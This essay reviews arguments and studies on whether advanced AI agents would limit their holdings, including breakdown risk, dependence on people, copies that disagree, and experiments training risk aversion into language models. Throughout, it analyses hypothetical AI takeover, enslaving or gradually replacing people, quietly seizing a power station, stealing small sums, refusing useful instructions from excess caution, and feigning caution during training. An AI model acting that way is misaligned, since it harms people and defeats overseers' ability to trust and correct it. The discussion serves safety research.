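One reader on Overcoming Bias thought Hanson was combining two problems: failing to keep something the same, and failing to change it when its surroundings change. Modules help mainly with the first. Another reader there argued that cities keep working for centuries while the states around them collapse, and someone replied that the only thing that lasts is people's wish to live in the same place. A third reader thought systems were too varied for any general answer.

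Hanson doesn't claim that everything large decays. Life on Earth and industries with many competing firms keep adapting, although individual organisms die and individual firms slow down. But this doesn't help an agent much if it wants to pursue its own goals, because a competitor that replaced it might keep the economy healthy while using everything for other purposes.

The agent could instead rewrite its systems before they become too hard to maintain. Suppose upkeep rises by one unit a year and a complete rewrite costs 50 units. Rewriting every ten years then gives the lowest average total cost, about 10 units a year. Such decay limits an agent's size only if the costs grow faster than the system. AI has already made programs much cheaper to write, as The Shape of Code observes. The most difficult case is an agent that has to rewrite itself, because it could introduce a new design fault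 or change its own goals.

### Vital parts and spare parts

Hanson's argument is about systems that an agent could at least inspect and redesign. Neyer is more worried about things the agent can't control. An agent may know that one of its processors has failed, but replacing it requires people in the data centre, a manufacturer that is still in business and open trade routes. The agent can't see most of this supply chain, and a collapse in international trade could make the part unavailable.

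Dismantling a vital part by mistake is worse than sparing a useless one, because the agent may destroy itself. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit by dismantling a spare factory and loses 10,000 by dismantling a vital one. A risk-neutral agent should then dismantle a factory only if the chance that it is vital is below about 0.01 percent. Neyer concludes that an agent would have reason to support all the people and organisations it might depend on.

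In the comments on Neyer's essay, Donald Hobson replies that an advanced AI would understand its power plant at least as well as humans do, and wouldn't destroy it before building something better. Before destroying a factory, the agent could also find out what it supplies or stockpile its products. Uncertainty about what is vital therefore gives an agent reason to move carefully, but doesn't necessarily protect everything forever.

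The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts Neyer's point as a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually replacing them with machines. He also points out that many rulers who needed cheap labour enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Neyer welcomes the distinction between sudden and gradual, and agrees that enslavement is a risk, but doubts that an AI could enslave everyone without first creating a world government. Ngo's examples are a serious problem for the claim that dependence would make an AI gentle, because an AI can need people to keep working without wanting them to do well.

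### Copies that disagree

Making copies protects an agent against losing one data centre, but Neyer thinks each copy could become a rival. Suppose an agent runs in two data centres and each copy decides that the other is faulty. Neither can prove that it is the healthy one. The original could keep a switch that turns the other copy off, but this helps only if the original never becomes faulty.

Hobson suggests using three copies and a majority vote, or a cryptographic protocol for reaching agreement. This works for many hardware faults. But if a faulty copy can send different messages to the others, and the messages are unsigned, it takes four copies in total to tolerate one faulty copy, which is a standard result in computing.

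Voting works less well if the copies disagree because they have learned different things. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, notes that useful copies will receive different information and may end up in states that none of them expected. The agent might prefer a limited program that could prove its goals were compatible and would shut down after finishing its task. But Salosensaari observes that guaranteeing this looks much like the problem humans face in controlling AI.

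Hobson argues that Neyer's position is inconsistent, because if an exact copy is too dangerous to create, humans with completely different goals should seem even more dangerous. Ngo makes a similar point about trusting copies more than the rest of the world. Neyer could answer that humans already exist and the agent needs them, while a new copy is optional. But humans can make unpredictable decisions and build rival AI systems, so depending on them is risky too.

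### A breakdown chance of one in 10^40

Hobson replies more generally that an advanced AI would consist of tiny, well-designed machines with many backups and very good self-repair. It might estimate its chance of breaking down at around 10^−40, and could lower it further. Hobson gives no calculation or time period, but the figure wouldn't be hard to reach if failures were independent. If 31 machines each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is below 10^−40.

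The possibility of a shared fault makes a breakdown probability as low as 10^−40 hard to believe. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent has misunderstood how its machines fail, and a 1 percent chance of breakdown if it has, its overall chance of breakdown is at least 10^−8. To justify 10^−40, the agent would need almost unlimited confidence in its own reasoning, which it can check only with more reasoning and evidence.

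However, the agent could ignore breakdown in most decisions even if the risk were much higher than 10^−40. A risk of 10^−8 would give it little reason to stay small unless further growth made the risk much higher. Hobson also concedes that dependence on human-made chips would be a weakness at first, but expects the AI to fix it quickly. Much of the disagreement with Neyer is therefore about how long this early period would last and how dangerous it would be.

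### Effects that no controller can track

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim than Neyer's. They argue that the parts of an AI system affect one another and their surroundings in more ways than any built-in controller could detect, predict and correct. Over time, the effects that help the parts survive and spread would accumulate. Landry and Ellen expect this to make the world unlivable for humans, whatever goals the AI started with.

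The first step is probably right. A controller that is only part of a system can't keep track of everything the system does to itself and to the world. But control doesn't usually require this. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking any of the molecules in the air.

The outcome depends on whether the uncorrected effects build up. If natural recovery and general repairs remove a fixed share of the damage each year, the total levels off, just as holdings do with a steady inflow and proportional loss. Landry and Ellen's argument therefore requires at least one kind of harm that accumulates and that nobody notices or can reverse in time. Such harm is possible. Coolant chemicals damaged the ozone layer for years before scientists understood the danger, although governments were then able to phase them out.

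For harmful effects to spread by selection, the AI's parts must also make varying copies of themselves. Error-correcting codes and inspection are meant to prevent this variation. They might fail, but the argument has to show that they must fail and that the AI couldn't correct the results afterwards. Even if Landry and Ellen are right, the conditions that accumulate are those that suit the AI's parts. That would give humans a reason to fear a self-maintaining AI, but it would give the AI little reason to limit its holdings.

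### When an agent could do without people

An advanced agent could stop depending on human labour, but a few limits would remain however advanced it was. It could never be completely certain that its designs and reasoning were sound. Finnveden and colleagues add that it would eventually run out of usable energy, and that a more powerful alien civilisation could stop it. They think a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive most natural disasters. For example, if dust blocked out the sun for several years, it could use other sources of energy.

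Ngo asks which capability would end it, and whether nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, is the only realistic answer. It probably isn't, because ordinary factories and robots would be enough if together they could make and repair everything they used. Control over human workers would also protect an AI against many breakdowns without new manufacturing technology, but the AI would still depend on the workers.

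Making everything is hard, partly because each industry relies on others. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) gives the example of furnace linings, which have to be made in other furnaces. Nearly all electrical insulation comes from the petrochemical industry. A 1980 study assumed that a self-copying system could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts, but Marinko says the remaining parts are the hardest to make, including computer chips, precision bearings and sensors. Machines also age, and there is almost no evidence about how they hold up beyond about 50 years.

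Marinko thinks self-copying probes are physically possible but may be impractical because of manufacturing and ageing. Readers replied that asteroids contain carbon compounds, that glass could serve as insulation, and that engineers might design machines more like living things. The problem is easier on Earth because an AI could start with existing mines, factories and power stations instead of raw rock.

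Researchers have made some of the parts for a machine intended to build copies of itself on the Moon. In 2022, Ellery reported 3D-printed electric motors, a key component, but not yet printed computing devices. Ellery and Eiben planned to use vacuum tubes for computing because they need only a few materials, most of them easy to extract on the Moon. But tubes are bulky, so a conventional computer made from them would be enormous.

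AI data centres still need people for physical repairs. Neyer said in 2022 that it was very hard even to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably. Neyer suggested watching for a sealed data centre that could repair everything inside it using discarded electronics. This would be a clear warning that AI was becoming less dependent on people, although the data centre would still need electricity and old machines from outside.

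## What risk attitudes AI systems have and can be given

An AI system's attitude to risk partly determines whether it would avoid dangerous holdings. Researchers have started to measure and train this attitude in language models, mostly with questions about imaginary money.

### What current models choose

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models economic decisions to make and found that risk preferences were stable within each model but differed widely between models. One cause was alignment tuning, the training that makes a model helpful, honest and harmless. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent, and this caution persisted when prompts encouraged risk-taking.

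Other studies have found less stability. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares conversational models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models tended towards rational choices, which hardly changed with the order of the options or with whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. The conversational models' choices changed with both, and also changed when the models had to learn the odds from past outcomes instead of reading them. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between the two groups. This fits the small trial by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which some models found the reckless option only when they were allowed to reason before answering.

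A model that answers cautiously may not have a general dislike of risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every coin toss until the game ends. The average prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. Huang and colleagues warn that a model can look just as cautious without reasoning as people do. Models also have trouble adjusting their caution to the stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), a study of six models, reports negative average scores on hard science questions with a heavy penalty for mistakes, so the models would have done better to decline every question.

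Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested four models before training them to be cautious. The table shows how often each model made the choice that suits a very risk-averse agent, in percent:

| Model | Enormous prizes, odds in numbers | Odds in words | Free choice of how much to stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 70 | 9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4 | 86 | 19 |
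| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 19 | 11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 97 | 8 |

The tests used different questions, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But these results make it hard to call Gemma-4-31B either cautious or bold. When the models could choose how much of a budget to stake, the median answer from all four was the entire budget. When asked about their own attitudes, three of the four gave risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking answers about half the time each.

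### A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) is a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, published by a research organisation in June 2026. They want AI companies to train systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth, including the present value of its future payments. This is constant absolute risk aversion, and their main example sets α at 0.01 per dollar.

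Making an AI risk-averse is meant to limit the harm it could do if it has goals its developers didn't intend. With the risk-aversion parameter α at 0.01, such an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 to a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, if it got nothing otherwise. Developers could therefore buy its cooperation for about 10 cents a day. The offer fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay.

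Thornley and MacAskill chose this function partly because it has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to justify every risk, and because an AI that follows it doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. The function also makes training easier, because trainers can tell which choice is right without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is or whether it counts its copies' money as its own.

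They also expect the agent to keep this attitude after reflecting on it. An agent with this function maximizes expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose. Samuelson's theorem applies to it, so expecting to face the same choice many times gives it no reason to become bolder.

### What the function means for holdings

With α at 0.01, the agent's utility rises quickly and then almost stops:

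| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 |
| $100 | 0.632 |
| $500 | 0.993 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

Any amount of wealth beyond the first $1,000 adds less than 0.00005 to the agent's utility. An agent with $1,000 would risk all of it for unlimited wealth only if its chance of losing were below about 1 in 22,000.

The agent still prefers more money to less. Going from $1,000 to $1,400 adds very little utility, but the agent would accept the extra $400 if it were free and safe. An extra $1,000 of starting wealth makes all later differences in utility smaller by the same factor, about 22,000, so the agent's choices between gambles don't change. Thornley and MacAskill point out that small utility differences also don't imply that the agent will work less hard for money. The function therefore makes the agent reluctant to risk what it has, but doesn't give it a natural point at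 which to stop acquiring more.

The same mathematics explains why independent background risk doesn't affect its choices. Let X be the result of a gamble and Y the unrelated gains and losses on everything else the agent owns. The agent wants to make the average of e^(−α(X + Y)) as small as possible. When X and Y are independent,

average of e^(−α(X + Y)) = average of e^(−αX) × average of e^(−αY)

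The last term is the same whichever gamble the agent picks, so it can't change which one is best. An agent of this kind can ignore the ordinary, unrelated breakage of its old machines when it decides whether to take a new one.

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion must still account for shared causes of failure. Suppose its risk-aversion coefficient is 0.01 per dollar, a new machine is equally likely to gain $100 or lose $40, and its other machines have an even chance of losing $100 in total. If the two losses are independent, the new machine is worth about $7 to the agent, the same as if it owned nothing else. If the same defect causes both losses, accepting the machine is as bad for the agent as losing about $17 for certain. A risk-neutral agent would value the machine at $30 in either case.

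Large liabilities matter even more. An agent with α at 0.01 would refuse a free machine that is almost certain to earn a fortune but has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a $2,000 loss, regardless of the size of the fortune or the agent's existing wealth. Most serious machinery can do more damage than that, so this agent would own very little of it unless someone else covered the losses. With α at 0.000001, another value that Thornley and MacAskill consider, the agent would treat the possible $2,000 loss almost as a risk-neutral agent does. The limit on holdings therefore depends on α as well as on the form of the function.

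### Whether caution carries over to enormous stakes

Some work on language models uses "risk aversion" to mean guarding against a model's worst outputs, such as toxic text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train for this that lets users adjust the level of caution. A model trained this way could still be risk-neutral in resources.

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does, using imaginary prizes. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 percent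 of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked answers, raised the share of safe choices to about 70 percent, whether or not the training included questions with equally good options. Direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52 percent. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, reached 39 percent. Zhang and colleagues saw similar effects in four other models. They conclude that the caution carries over, but not reliably enough to serve as a failsafe. I agree, since at 70 percent a model would still take the risky option in about 3 cases out of 10.

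Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They wrote 12 descriptions of an agent with α at 0.01, varying the style and the number of worked examples. For each description, they put the text in the prompt of one copy of the model, the teacher, and trained a second copy to match the teacher's responses without seeing the text. The training used 960 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a better-paid but less secure job, and none of the numbered menus of gambles that Zhang's test uses.

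The table shows how often each model chose the safe option on that test, in percent, averaged over medium, high and enormous stakes. It gives the best of the 12 descriptions and the best of three methods from Zhang and colleagues that train directly on small gambles:

| Model | Before training | Character training | Description in prompt | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 54 | 85 | 69 |
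| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 86 | 87 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 39 | 86 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 91 | 88 | 89 |

Choosing the best of 12 descriptions makes character training look somewhat more effective than it is. Even so, the Gemma models took on the character almost completely, while the Qwen models could act it out when prompted but kept only part of it. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first 2 million tokens of training, then improved sharply. In all four models, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than instructions for particular situations.

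The results change with the format of the test, and neither character training nor direct training is clearly better across formats. Dhoot and colleagues put the odds into words, hid the decision inside a longer task, had the model act through a software tool, or let it choose how much to stake. Averaged over these four tests, character training reached 90 and 95 percent on the two Qwen models, while the best direct method reached 57 and 50 percent. On the Gemma models, direct training did better by about 8 percentage points.

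### Caution without calibration

An agent with the intended function should still accept good bets, such as a 75 percent chance of $600 instead of a certain $5. Gemma-4-31B looks like the greatest success in the table, but it seems to have learned a simpler rule than the intended function. When it could choose how much to stake, it always staked nothing, although the intended agent would usually stake about 13 percent of the budget. It also refused the better gamble in all 64 questions that tested for excessive caution. It typically answered in two tokens, without any calculation.

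An agent that refuses every visible gamble doesn't weigh a machine's output against its chance of failure. It may therefore turn down useful machines and keep dangerous ones if keeping them looks like the safe choice.

The caution also extended to only some resources. With its best description, Gemma-4-31B chose the risk-averse option in 81 percent of questions about GPU-hours, up from 23 percent before training. On questions about saving lives, the figure stayed at 15 percent. On questions about a user's money, it rose only from 21 to 26 percent, but under the description the model should follow the user's preferences there, so the small rise isn't necessarily a failure.

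The training did not remove wealth-seeking, even though the same description includes the words "I am content with enough". After training, Gemma-4-31B gave risk-averse answers to 99 percent of questions about its attitude to risk, but it still gave wealth-seeking answers 80 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent before. So a model can learn to avoid gambles and still seek more wealth, much as one would expect from the utility function.

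As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of such answers rose from 33 percent to between 68 and 78 percent, depending on the description. An agent that cares less about the future might neglect maintenance. The models' general knowledge barely changed. All of these choices were hypothetical, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters, so we don't know how a much larger model would treat resources it actually controlled.

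### Seeking control to reduce risk

A risk-averse AI might want control because control makes the future more predictable. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that wants more paperclips in the world. If it cooperates, the number of paperclips depends on unpredictable human decisions, whereas taking over would remove much of that uncertainty.

Their reply is that a failed takeover leaves the AI just as exposed to the uncertainty as cooperation does. Suppose again that a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success and that the AI thinks it has a 51 percent chance of being paid for cooperating. The AI then faces the uncertainty without payment in 49 percent of cases if it cooperates and 50 percent if it rebels. A payment also makes bad outcomes less bad. In their example, a payment worth 392.95 paperclips is enough to make the AI cooperate if there is no uncertainty, and 393.18 is enough no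 matter how much uncertainty there is.

This is a good reply when seizing control is risky, but breakage also gives an agent reasons to seek control in ways that aren't risky. Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 has a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 because it depends on somebody else's power supply. It would pay about $770 to remove that risk, while a risk-neutral agent would pay $100. If it could buy the power station, or quietly gain control of it with no chance of getting caught, its caution would give it a reason to do so. A guarantee against the loss would weaken this motive.

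In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader objected that waiting is also risky for an AI if rival systems may soon appear, so a cautious AI might still try to seize power. Elsewhere in the thread, a defender of the proposal described the AI as always wanting about $400 more than it has and caring about little beyond that. At $10 a day, it would get the $400 in 40 days, so distant dangers would hardly matter to it. That helps only if the AI doesn't expect rivals to appear within those 40 days. The defender also conceded that if the AI thought only winning a war could prevent a catastrophe, it would care only about its chance of winning.

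### Refusing useful risks and stealing small sums

Caution can make an AI less useful. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny chance of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

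For other goals, they rely on payment. An AI that expects to be able to spend its pay after a catastrophe can use it to reduce the harm, so it worries mainly about catastrophes whose harm it can't reduce. If it is 50 percent sure of being able to do so, it will follow instructions that double the risk of catastrophe. At 90 percent it will accept a tenfold increase, and at 99.9 percent a thousandfold increase. Being 99.9 percent sure is hard to justify when the catastrophe might also destroy whoever was going to pay.

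The proposal covers only the AI's own resources. Hedge funds use pay to encourage traders who are cautious with their own money to take risks with the fund's money, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest doing the same with AI systems. This would keep an AI useful for running a company or a data centre, but its caution about its own resources wouldn't limit how many machines it held on the company's behalf. The scheme would need careful design, because Ouyang and colleagues found that the caution from alignment tuning also affected models' economic forecasts, where none of their own money was at stake.

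Too much risk aversion can lead an AI to steal a small sum rather than cooperate. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal for a 99 percent chance of $10. With α at 0.01 it cooperates, but with α at 0.1 it steals, because the first few dollars are then worth so much to it. This is why Thornley and MacAskill don't recommend a higher α.

By the same calculation, an AI with an α of 0.01 would still steal if it could take about $70 or more. Raising the payment hardly helps, since with a 51 percent chance of being paid, even an unlimited payment would raise this threshold only to about $72. Making the payment more reliable helps much more. If the AI were 99 percent sure of being paid $394, it wouldn't steal any smaller amount at the same odds.

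### Keeping the trait through training

Later training could erode the AI's caution, especially if it rewards bold behaviour. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI throughout its reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a numerical reward for doing tasks well. Each payment would raise the AI's utility in proportion to the reward just earned. If every success is meant to add 0.1 to utility and α is 0.01, the AI receives about $10.50 for the first success and about $69 for the ninth. Any strategy with a higher average reward then also has a higher expected utility, so training for skill never conflicts with the AI's caution.

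However, an AI that ignored the money and cared only about reward would make the same choices when trained with this method as one that valued the money in the intended way. Trainers couldn't tell from the rewards which of the two they had produced, so they would still need tests in which the two would choose differently.

An AI that already has ambitious goals and knows it is in training could also pretend to be cautious until its developers trust it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this would defeat the method. They hope to teach caution before such goals develop, and cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. But a habit learned from so few examples may also be easy to lose.
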